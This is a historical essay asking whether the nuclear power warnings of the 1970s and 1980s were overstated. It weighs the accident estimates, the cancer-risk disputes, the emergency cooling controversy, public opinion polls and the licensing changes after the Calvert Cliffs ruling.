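# The nuclear power backlash of the 1970s and 1980s: were the warnings overstated, and what did they cost?

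## Nuclear power, its critics and the claim of a false alarm

Nuclear power is electricity made from the heat that atoms give off when they split. The Soviet Union first fed it into a grid in 1954, Britain opened the first full-scale station in 1956, and by the late 1960s American utilities were ordering reactors faster than the government could review them. Over the next two decades, a growing number of scientists, environmental groups and people living near planned plants warned of disastrous accidents, radiation deaths and the spread of nuclear weapons to many more countries. Rules tightened, costs rose, and most of the democracies that had led the field started almost no new plants.

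Many people now cite this history as a false alarm, meaning a warning that leads to costly precautions against a harm that was absent or much smaller than stated. They argue that the reactors that were never built would have been safe, that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and that the resulting pollution killed far more people than reactors ever have. A version of this argument is now American policy. In a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, of shielding Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring pollution from other fuels. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that utilities later completed, but only two of those it has authorised since have entered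 commercial operation.

### How a reactor works and how it fails

In a pressurised water reactor, a common commercial design, uranium fuel sits in a core of 150 to 200 fuel assemblies inside a steel vessel. Neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing heat and more neutrons that keep the reaction going. As the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* explains, water under pressure carries the heat from the core to a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate loop. The steam turns a turbine, which drives a generator, much as in a coal plant.

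Operators cannot switch a reactor fully off. They can stop the chain reaction very quickly by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. Touran (2011), an engineer, puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and below 1 per cent within a day. In a large plant, whose core produces 3 billion watts of heat at full power, 1 per cent is still 30 million watts.

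Pumps have to keep cooling the core long after the reactor has stopped. They normally run on electricity from the grid, with diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. If cooling stops altogether, the fuel heats up past its melting point. This is called a core melt, whether or not any radioactivity escapes the building.

Reactor designers provided two main defences against a release of radioactive material. The emergency core cooling system uses duplicate equipment to feed water rapidly into the core if the normal coolant drains off, for example because a large pipe breaks. The containment building, a sealed shell of concrete and steel with walls three to five feet thick, surrounds the reactor and is meant to hold in whatever escapes from the core.

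Engineers trusted the containment buildings of the early, small reactors to hold even if everything else failed. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history by two NRC historians, describes how that trust gave way. During the 1960s manufacturers went from designing 500-megawatt reactors to designing 1,000-megawatt ones, when nobody had experience running anything much above 200. Bigger cores give off more decay heat, but the manufacturers did not enlarge their containment buildings to match. In October 1967 a task force reported to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated the industry. The task force thought a core melt improbable, but concluded that melted fuel could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, with which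 engineers had very little experience.

The two major accidents of the period show what the containment is for. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water pour out while the control room instruments indicated it had closed. The operators thought the core was safely under water, and when they saw another part of the system filling up, they cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. The containment held, and Walker and Wellock report that fewer than 20 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine-131 reached the outside, out of 66 million in the reactor.

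The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no containment building. Explosions tore the reactor open, the exposed core burned, and radioactive material escaped for about nine days. A containment building would have made the accident far less severe, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Nuclear Incidents*.

### Radiation doses and weapons material

Specialists measure radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects both the energy the body absorbs and how damaging that type of radiation is. Older American documents use the millirem, and 100 millirem equal 1 mSv. Everyone receives some radiation from nature, largely by breathing radon, a gas that seeps from rock and soil. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation now estimates the worldwide average from natural sources at about 3.0 mSv a year. Its 2008 estimate was 2.4, and the rise comes mainly from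 more data and better methods, according to *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), a notice from Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA. The Australian average is about 1.7 mSv a year.

The two million people around Three Mile Island received an average of about 0.01 mSv from the accident by the NRC's estimate, roughly what a person gets in a day from the worldwide background. A CT scan of the spine delivers 10 mSv, about a thousand times as much. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*, a news report on a survey of the evidence, reports that if 100 people each took 100 mSv in a short time, on average one would develop cancer because of it and 42 would develop cancer from other causes. Scientists still dispute whether doses as small as those around Three Mile Island do any harm.

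Nuclear power is connected with weapons more through the plants that serve reactors than through the reactors themselves. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb makers want about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises this share, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors has most of what it needs to enrich it for bombs.

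Used fuel is another source of material for a bomb. Some of the uranium in any uranium reactor turns into plutonium, which stays mixed into fuel that is too radioactive to handle or steal easily. Reprocessing chemically separates out the plutonium and the leftover uranium, and the plutonium can then go into fresh fuel or into a bomb. A country that runs reactors on imported fuel and never reprocesses it can neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium. The arguments over the spread of weapons were therefore largely about who should own enrichment and reprocessing plants.

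### From the ordering boom to Chernobyl

The boom in reactor orders began in 1963, when General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, less than it expected to spend building it. Its rival Westinghouse soon made similar offers. American utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up nearly half of the generating capacity they ordered, partly because reactors did not pollute the air as coal plants did. Organised opposition dates from about 1970. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to assess the environmental effects of new plants itself, which gave opponents many more openings to contest a licence. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress broke up the AEC the same year,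 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in January 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, and the one at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986.

Historians of the industry mostly place its turning point before Three Mile Island, although people tend to remember the accident as the turning point. Benson (2022) supports the earlier date in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*. Benson counted regulatory documents and timed licence reviews, and found that new requirements multiplied and reviews began to lengthen around 1970. Construction permits that the AEC issued before the 1971 court ruling took 14 months on average, and those that utilities applied for afterwards took 33. The ruling cannot account for the whole trend, which had started in the late 1960s.

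### What the false-alarm claim requires

To say that the critics of nuclear power raised a false alarm that cost lives is to assert four things at once:

1. The warnings changed policy.
2. The policy stopped reactors.
3. What replaced the reactors did serious harm.
4. The warnings were overstated.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The rules certainly changed, but critics were not the only people who wanted them to. The AEC's own panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, prodded the agency into studying core melts in 1966, years before there was a national movement against reactors, so some of the tightening might have come without a public campaign. Some critics also deny that regulators became too strict. *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*, a magazine essay by a former executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists,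 a leading group of critics, blames the industry's safety shortcuts and lax regulation for holding nuclear power back.

Stricter rules were not necessarily what stopped the building. Trump's count of authorisations doesn't show that they were, because a regulator can approve only the plants that someone applies to build. Benson notes that utilities proposed no new plants in the 1980s and abandoned many half-built ones as interest rates rose, forecasts of demand fell and construction ran far over budget. Regulation may have caused a good part of the overspending, but economists have argued for decades about how much.

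The harm depends on what utilities burned instead, as coal is much dirtier than gas. Many leading environmental thinkers and organisations of the time openly favoured coal over nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel", according to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020).

Any figure for the lives lost also depends on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if more reactors had been built. Nobody can observe the deaths those reactors would have prevented, so the figure depends heavily on what researchers assume would have happened.

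In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) considered a world in which reactor building had not fallen after Chernobyl. They used satellite data from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affect air pollution, then converted pollution into years of life with a standard formula. They estimated that the fall in building had led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide since 1986, including 141 million in the United States. They cautioned that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally", and they could not quantify the accidents that having fewer reactors may have prevented.

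Reason's *How We Screwed Up Nuclear Power* reports a scenario by Peter Lang of the Australian National University that starts a decade earlier, in 1976. In it, nuclear power keeps expanding and by 2015 has replaced all coal-fired electricity and three-quarters of gas-fired electricity, avoiding up to 9.5 million deaths from air pollution. Lang also calculates that nuclear electricity would now cost about a tenth of what it does if the early trends had continued, a reduction that would be hard for any technology to achieve.

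Neither estimate describes a world without the warnings. Makarin and colleagues remove the aftermath of a real disaster, broadly of the kind critics had feared. Lang removes whatever slowed the growth of nuclear power after 1976, whether protest, regulation, expensive credit or weak demand. Attributing either toll to the critics requires showing how much of the slowdown they caused.

The warnings about nuclear power could have been overstated in two senses, which people often confuse. They could have been wrong in hindsight because later events contradicted them, or unreasonable when they were made because the available evidence did not support them.

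Anyone who doubted emergency cooling in 1971 had decent grounds. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho let the water escape from a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core and then injected emergency coolant. About 90 per cent of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. Walker and Wellock call the results "hardly conclusive", because the model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed from a real one in other ways. Still, there was little other evidence, and the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling system began to work as designed, but the operators reduced its flow. Official reassurances look no better in hindsight, because before that accident regulators and the industry had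 thought so severe a failure close to incredible.

Some of the charges against the critics do not depend on whether an accident happened later. The Hoover Institution's *Nuclear Power*, a book chapter hostile to the environmental movement, complains that activists picked imagined accidents and their death tolls out of the risk studies and ignored the tiny probabilities attached to them. If they did, they misled people at the time.

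Hindsight is also a weak test because a warning people act on may prevent the harm it describes. Benson found that reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 1 per cent longer later reported about 0.4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents a month. The comparison accounts for the plants' age and technical features, but Benson acknowledges that it cannot show that the extra scrutiny caused the difference.

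## What the critics warned of, and why the public believed them

Critics took their most frightening numbers from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to paying up to $500 million in damages after a reactor accident, and its atomic energy committee wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). WASH-740 considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth of what a large plant produces today. It placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter. It estimated that if the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, up to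 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would reach $7 billion.

To judge how likely such an accident was, the AEC polled experts and settled on roughly one chance in a million for each year a reactor operated. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

In 1964 the AEC began to update the study, and some of its staff hoped that better safety equipment would lower its estimates. Walker (1992) reconstructed what happened from the agency's files in *Containing the Atom*. Reactors had grown, so the Brookhaven team now assumed one generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity. They supposed that its core melted, its safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. One of their estimates reached 45,000 deaths. They left out casualty figures, which they thought too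 uncertain and too inflammatory, and put the damage at $17 billion. Kenneth Downes, who led the team, told a meeting in December 1964 that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

The AEC hoped that a low probability would soften these results, and hired the Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. American reactors of all types had by then run for about 1,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each reactor-year, the chance of getting through 1,500 of them without one is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about one in 500. A clean record of that length therefore allows 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is no higher than about one in 500. The firm reported this figure, although it believed the true risk was smaller. Wellock notes that a risk of one in 500 would mean two catastrophes a year with 1,000 reactors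 running. Another method, which relied partly on judgement, produced odds between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. The regulatory staff thought these estimates useless.

The AEC never published the update. It consulted the nuclear industry about the drafts, then admitted to Congress in a two-page letter in June 1965 that damages could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957. David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a plant at Bodega Bay in California, asked for the full study. Commissioner John Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was planned. Pesonen then accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study, which was essentially true.

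Palfrey had at first wanted to publish, and his argument to his colleagues was one that nuclear opponents seldom improved on. He had told them that they were calling the risk small enough to impose on city dwellers but too large for manufacturers to bear without government insurance.

### Cancer from plants that work normally

Other critics warned that nuclear power would kill people even without an accident. Their dispute with the AEC began over fallout from weapons tests. American infant mortality had fallen quickly from 1935 to 1950 and then more slowly. Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, assumed that it should have kept falling at the earlier rate, and he blamed fallout for the excess deaths. In October 1968 he put the total at 375,000. The next year *Esquire* rushed his article "The Death of All Children" into print and promoted it with full-page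 newspaper advertisements, and he explained his claim on national television.

Sternglass's reasoning was poor, and people who had no reason to protect the AEC pointed this out at the time. Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, British scientists who usually disagreed with the agency, extended the same trend backwards and found it implied that every American infant would have died less than a century earlier. Sulpha drugs and antibiotics also probably explain the fast decline in infant mortality before 1950. K. G. Luning, whose experiments on mice Sternglass cited, replied that his mice had received at least 1,000 times the dose a person could get from a bomb test. *Environment*, a magazine often fiercely critical of the AEC, rejected one of Sternglass's articles. Some scientists who doubted the thesis, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, still wanted research on it, but the claim of 375,000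 deaths was already unreasonable when Sternglass made it.

Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory in California, wrote one of the rebuttals. He thought Sternglass had overstated the effect at least a hundredfold, but calculated that fallout might still have killed as many as 4,000 infants. AEC officials liked the criticism of Sternglass and asked Tamplin to publish his own estimate separately, in a technical journal, but he refused.

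Tamplin and his superior at Livermore, John Gofman, then turned to power plants. In October 1969 they told an engineering conference in San Francisco that the permitted dose of radiation could cause many thousands of cancers a year. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, a history hostile to both men, sets out how they got there:

1. The permitted average dose to the public was 1.7 mSv a year. They supposed that every American received it from birth, which comes to about 50 mSv by the age of 30.
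2. They assumed that each 10 mSv raises the cancer rate by 1 per cent, so the rate would rise by 5 per cent.
3. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year. Five per cent of 280 is 14, or 14,000 extra cases among the roughly 100 million people over 30.
4. They added 2,000 cases for the greater sensitivity of young children, making 16,000. (Walker gives the figure as 17,000.)

They soon doubled the estimate to 32,000 by assuming that radiation was twice as potent. The calculation relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Gofman acknowledged that the solid human evidence came from far higher doses.

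Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought Gofman and Tamplin's estimate was ten times too high even on their own assumptions. The quarrel led the government to commission a review from the National Academy of Sciences, whose committee worked through nearly the same hypothetical case in 1972. It estimated 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate counted cancer cases, not all of which are fatal, so it looks high but not absurd as an answer to the question they had asked.

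Gofman and Tamplin's figure of 32,000 applied only if 200 million people all received the dose limit. That limit applied at the edge of a plant's site, and nobody could explain how so many people might receive it. The two men themselves admitted that the public was getting nowhere near that dose. Theos Thompson, an AEC commissioner, estimated that all the plants operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year. Anyone who read 32,000 as a forecast was badly misled, and Gofman and Tamplin did little to prevent it.

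Gofman and Tamplin's original request, a tenfold cut in the permitted dose, was moderate. Unknown to them, the AEC's regulatory staff was arguing for deeper cuts, and in June 1971 the agency proposed design targets about a hundred times below the old limits. By then Gofman and Tamplin were demanding zero emissions, and Gofman had said that AEC officials did not have "a shred of honesty" among them. Gofman's later paper *Estimated Production of Human Lung Cancers by Plutonium from Worldwide Weapons-Test Fallout* predicted that a fully developed nuclear industry would cause 500,000 extra lung cancer deaths a year, even if it contained 99.99 per cent of its plutonium.

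### The case against emergency cooling

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had better support for its warnings. It was founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, and it took up reactor safety when it contested a licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. In July 1971 it reported that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" if a reactor lost its coolant, and that the resulting catastrophe might exceed anything the country had known in peacetime. It called for a halt to new operating licences until the AEC had settled the matter, and for an independent review of plants already running.

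The UCS had no new data and drew largely on the failed Idaho cooling tests. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had meanwhile found another problem, with the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel. If these turn brittle and shatter, the debris can keep water from flowing through the core. Manufacturers maintained that the tubes would survive up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

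In June 1971 the AEC hurriedly set an interim limit of 2,300°F. That autumn the UCS argued that the limit was too high and criticised the computer programs used to predict how the cooling would perform. Walker found that Oak Ridge's safety director had privately raised similar doubts with the AEC, and that the agency's task force was divided over the programs.

"Likely to fail" still went beyond the evidence, since some other tests had gone as engineers predicted. The UCS was also describing what would happen after a reactor lost coolant, not how often that would occur. Walker thinks the public argument obscured both points, and that engineers eventually resolved the cooling questions. But the UCS had the stronger case on whether the AEC knew enough in 1971 to license dozens of large reactors with confidence.

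### What officials and manufacturers promised

In 1963 Chauncey Starr, who ran a reactor company, said that a nuclear plant might be 150,000 times safer than a fossil-fuel plant in routine operation. The industry's trade body later argued against research into extreme accidents, saying that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

In one kind of accident, something routine goes wrong and the control rods then fail to stop the reactor. General Electric put the odds of this at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that outside experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, and multiplying tiny probabilities together is misleading when one defect can disable several parts at once. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, privately called General Electric's figures "fake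 probabilities". The company's figures were as careless as anything Sternglass published, though far fewer people heard of them.

Hanauer also led the task force on emergency cooling. In 1971 he learned that workers had dismantled the Idaho test model to build a better one, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the 12 researchers on the supporting work would soon lose their jobs without new funds. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" he asked. In public, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg said the regulatory staff's caution did not mean there was a serious problem.

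Employees who aired their doubts could be punished. A Livermore manager made Tamplin revise a conference paper that called for a halt to reactor construction, and in 1970 the laboratory transferred 11 of Tamplin's 12 staff members. Livermore and the AEC blamed budget cuts, but Walker concludes that the move was a reprisal. During the AEC's 1972 hearings on emergency cooling, opponents accused the agency of intimidating dissenting staff there too. Benson counts the damage to the AEC's credibility among the reasons Congress abolished it.

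The AEC was right about Sternglass and largely right about the doses people actually received. Most citizens couldn't check a dose calculation, but anyone could understand that the agency had hidden a report.

### Why these warnings caught on

Americans had learned to fear radiation before the country had many reactors. During a national argument over fallout in the late 1950s and early 1960s, they came to associate radiation with cancer and birth defects. The first local campaigns against power plants, at Bodega Bay and at Ravenswood in New York City, drew on that fear. Some people in the industry blamed vocabulary. In 1965 the president of the American Nuclear Society complained that terms such as "maximum credible accident" aroused primitive fears, and proposed that high school students design a friendly symbol called "Able Atom". The AEC did rename the maximum credible accident the "design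 basis accident".

Starr, by 1969 a dean of engineering, asked "How safe is safe enough?" and thought arithmetic could answer it. He used records of accidents and disease to compare the risks and benefits of many technologies, and found nuclear power safer than almost all of them. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues took his question as the title of a 1978 study, but put it to ordinary people. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses in Eugene, Oregon, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from handguns to food colouring. Some judged the benefits and others the risks. Participants also rated each item on nine seven-point scales, covering questions such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, how well science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

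People rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of almost every scale. In this and later studies, the team used factor analysis to find which ratings rose and fell together, and two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. "Dread" covers risks that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown" covers risks that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both. People felt far less dread about medical X-rays, which also expose them to radiation.

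The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a small group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members estimated that nuclear power would kill fewer Americans in an ordinary year than any other hazard, although their estimates for a disastrous year were enormous. They were worried about the accident in WASH-740, which had an official estimate of deaths but no reliable probability, so it is hard to attribute their ranking to simple ignorance.

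The sample was small and unusual, though, and ratings of this kind cannot establish whether people oppose nuclear power because they dread it or say they dread it because they already oppose it.

Such psychology explains why a warning might stick in one person's mind. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to explain how alarm spreads through a whole society. They start from the idea that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. An activist or journalist publicises a vivid case. Others, who know little about the subject, treat the growing concern as evidence and repeat it. Once enough people are worried, doubters keep quiet so as not to seem callous or ignorant. Their silence makes the belief look unanimous, which persuades more people, and politicians act on it. Kuran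 and Sunstein's main example is the scare over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State.

The start of the nuclear story fits the pattern of a cascade well. Sternglass in *Esquire* and Gofman and Tamplin in the *National Enquirer* supplied memorable claims that few readers could check. The later steps fit much less well. Doubters should fall silent in a cascade, but 29 radiation experts petitioned Congress against the alarm, and the AEC handed out rebuttals at scientific meetings. Tamplin's is the best-documented case of someone suffering for an unpopular opinion, and he was on the side of the alarm. A cascade should also move quickly, but opinion on nuclear power took more than a decade to turn.

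*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, opened on 16 March 1979, 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. The title comes from an engineers' joke about a molten core sinking all the way to China. In the film, an expert warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable, a comparison Downes had made privately in 1964. The film gave reporters a ready way to describe the real accident, but it came out too late to explain the doubts that pollsters had already recorded.

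### What moved the polls

The table lists national polls from Walker, HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* and APS's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. Their questions differ, and someone who likes nuclear power in general may not want a plant nearby.

| Date | Subject of the question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Source |
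|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | A plant in one's own community | 69% (no fear) | 20% (apprehensive) | Walker |
| Spring 1960 | Using atomic power for electricity | 64% | 6% | Walker |
| 1976 | Building more plants | 48% | 31% | HuffPost |
| October 1978 | A plant in one's own community | 35% | 56% | Resources |
| March 1999 | Building more plants | 26% | 60% | APS |

The warnings alone were probably not enough to turn the country against nuclear power, since they had not done so by the mid-1970s. Gofman, Tamplin and the UCS received heavy news coverage between 1969 and 1972, yet in 1976 supporters of new plants still led by 17 points. Opposition had grown a good deal since 1960, however, and in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, the pollster Louis Harris found a strong majority against a local plant for the first time.

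The accident had a smaller immediate effect on public opinion than people tend to remember. In one poll, 42 per cent said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not changed their opinion. The *Resources* review of more than 40 state and national polls concluded that support had not eroded and that most Americans still thought engineers could solve the safety problems. It also found that most expected another accident and disliked how officials had handled this one. Surveys over a longer period do show a shift. *Nuclear power attitude trends*, a paper from a government laboratory, reports a narrower margin of support after the accident, and Gallup recorded a sharp rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986.

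The evidence on how Chernobyl affected American opinion conflicts, even within one researcher's work. The sociologist Eugene Rosa wrote for the American Physical Society that the disaster turned an ambivalent public firmly against nuclear power. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports, from Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls, that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s and that Chernobyl had little effect. The earlier date looks more plausible. Fewer than 30 per cent of Americans favoured new plants even in the years before Chernobyl, though opposition did spike afterwards, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy*. In 1984, two years before the disaster, 46 per cent already rated the safety of existing plants low and 35 per cent rated it high, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. By 2025,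 57 per cent rated it high and 23 per cent low, according to Bisconti Research's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*.

Loss of trust is harder to test, because none of these polls tracked confidence in the regulators through the 1970s. It probably helps explain why people listened to Gofman and Tamplin when most radiation experts did not. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1976 poll found more people for new plants than against them after Congress had abolished the AEC, largely over its credibility.

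Opposition hardened in the early 1980s, although no American reactor had a comparable accident in those years. Rosa found that much of the change correlated with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. The correlation is weak evidence, but it suggests that many Americans had never fully separated nuclear power from nuclear weapons.

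## How the warnings changed law and licensing

American law changed before American opinion did. In 1976 polls, more Americans still supported new nuclear plants than opposed them. By then opponents had won a major court case and drawn the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into a year and a half of hearings on emergency cooling, and Congress had abolished the agency. The opponents didn't need a majority for any of this, because the licensing system gave a hearing to anyone who could find a lawyer and some expert witnesses.

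The economist Linda Cohen described the licensing process in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979). A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The AEC's staff reviewed the plant's safety and, from 1971, its environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed safety again. A licensing board then held a public hearing, which residents, environmental groups and state governments could join as intervenors, outside parties who contest a licence. Intervenors could argue that a plant broke a regulation, but not that the regulation was too weak. Changing a regulation required a separate rulemaking hearing, a court ruling or a new law.

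The AEC also granted construction permits before utilities had finished designing their plants, and settled the open safety questions during construction. New requirements could therefore apply to a plant that was already half built.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The AEC's worst defeat in court began with a dispute over the warm water that power plants discharge. Plants return cooling water to the river or bay 10 to 20°F warmer, which can harm fish, and reactors gave off more waste heat than coal plants. When state officials and members of Congress asked the AEC to act, it replied that it had legal authority only over radiation. It also feared that the cost of cooling towers would make reactors less competitive with coal, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970, ended the AEC's legal defence by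 requiring every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC took 11 months to write rules for doing so, and opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued over them.

Three federal appeal judges in Washington decided the case on 23 July 1971. In the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), they rejected four of the AEC's practices:

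1. Licensing boards ignored environmental issues unless someone at the hearing raised them.
2. Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at hearings announced before 4 March 1971, 14 months after the Act took effect.
3. If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for example on water quality, the boards looked no further.
4. Where the AEC had issued a construction permit before the Act, it would not consider changes to the plant until the owner applied to run it.

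The judges read the Act as requiring the AEC to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm and to consider abandoning the project. A water quality certificate shows only that pollution stays under a limit, not whether the plant is worth the harm it does. The judges also thought it "unrealistic to assume that there will always be an intervenor" with the money and knowledge to object. They did not find any reactor unsafe or order any to close.

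The AEC decided not to appeal, and had to write its own environmental statement for almost every plant it oversaw. *Calvert Cliffs*, a late-1971 article in *Resources*, counted 97 reactors with permits or licences pending, about a third of them under construction. The judges had urged the AEC to consider halting construction during the reviews. It mostly declined, and in November it allowed work on the Calvert Cliffs plant to continue.

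Some licensing continued after this, so the account Benson quotes, in which it "came to a standstill for 18 months", is too strong. In a sample of 116 reactors, Cohen found nine construction permits issued in 1972, compared with eight in 1970 and four in 1971. Fearing power shortages, Congress also let the AEC issue temporary operating licences without a full environmental review for about a year from June 1972.

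The ruling also opened the question of whether a plant's electricity was needed. At the hearing on Nine Mile Point 2 in New York State, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the AEC had to consider this, and whether saving energy would reduce the need. The licensing board refused to consider conservation. The AEC, expecting to lose in court, overruled the board, which then still approved the plant, reasoning that the utility could close older ones. Shortly afterwards, the utility delayed construction by a year because demand had fallen.

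### How much longer the reviews took

Benson's averages for construction permits, which exclude applications pending on the day of the ruling, are 14 months before it and 33 months after. The pending applications took an average of 40 months. Reviews for operating licences averaged 21 months before the ruling and 46 months for plants under review when it came.

The jump from 14 months to 40 exaggerates what the ruling did. Benson sorted the early applications by whether the AEC had finished with them by July 1971, so quick cases tended to land in the first group and slow ones in the second. Cohen avoided this problem by sorting them by the year in which the utility applied:

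| Year of application | Number of applications | Average months to permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 16 | 13.0 |
| 1967 | 25 | 13.0 |
| 1968 | 12 | 23.0 |
| 1969 | 11 | 28.4 |
| 1970 | 17 | 37.7 |
| 1971 | 12 | 34.5 |
| 1972 | 6 | 24.2 |
| 1973 | 24 | 26.8 |

Benson's earlier starting date for the rise in review times is more convincing than Cohen's, because reviews were already lengthening among plants that got their permits before the ruling. Cohen attributes the rise between 1967 and 1968 to the ruling, but a typical application from 1968 took 23 months, so the AEC would have finished reviewing it by the end of 1970, before the ruling. Reviews most likely lengthened because the AEC was overwhelmed. Its caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, and the reactors became larger and less familiar.

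Calvert Cliffs made this backlog worse for a few years, but it cannot explain why reviews for operating licences kept getting longer through the 1970s, well after the AEC had learned to write environmental statements. Safety requirements were also changing. In November 1970 the AEC published its first regulatory guides, which were advice to utilities on how to satisfy the regulations. It issued 36 new ones on plant design and construction in 1973 alone, and its successor revised 30 in 1978. The guides were not legally binding, and Benson warns that some of the early ones probably explained requirements that already existed. Even so, a utility that started designing a plant in 1970 could expect the advice to change several times before it finished.

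### Emergency cooling and the end of the AEC

The Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups had been raising doubts about emergency cooling in one licensing case after another. In January 1972 the AEC opened a rulemaking hearing to settle the matter for every plant at once. An alliance of 60 organisations took part, along with three states, several utilities and the four reactor manufacturers. The hearing took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages.

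The final rule was only modestly stricter than the interim one. It lowered the maximum fuel-tube temperature allowed in a calculated accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. But it applied to reactors already running, which was rare for a major new requirement. When a regulator requires a design change at a plant already licensed or under construction, engineers call it a backfit.

By 1978, Cohen found, regulators had ordered only two major backfits, fire protection and emergency cooling. They ordered the fire protection, which cost about $1 million a plant, after a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle had ignited the insulation on electrical cables, and the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Emergency cooling was far more expensive, and Consolidated Edison shut its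 Indian Point 1 reactor in New York State rather than install it. Changes on paper were much more common than backfits. Regulators required some amendment to the design in every application for a construction permit that they approved.

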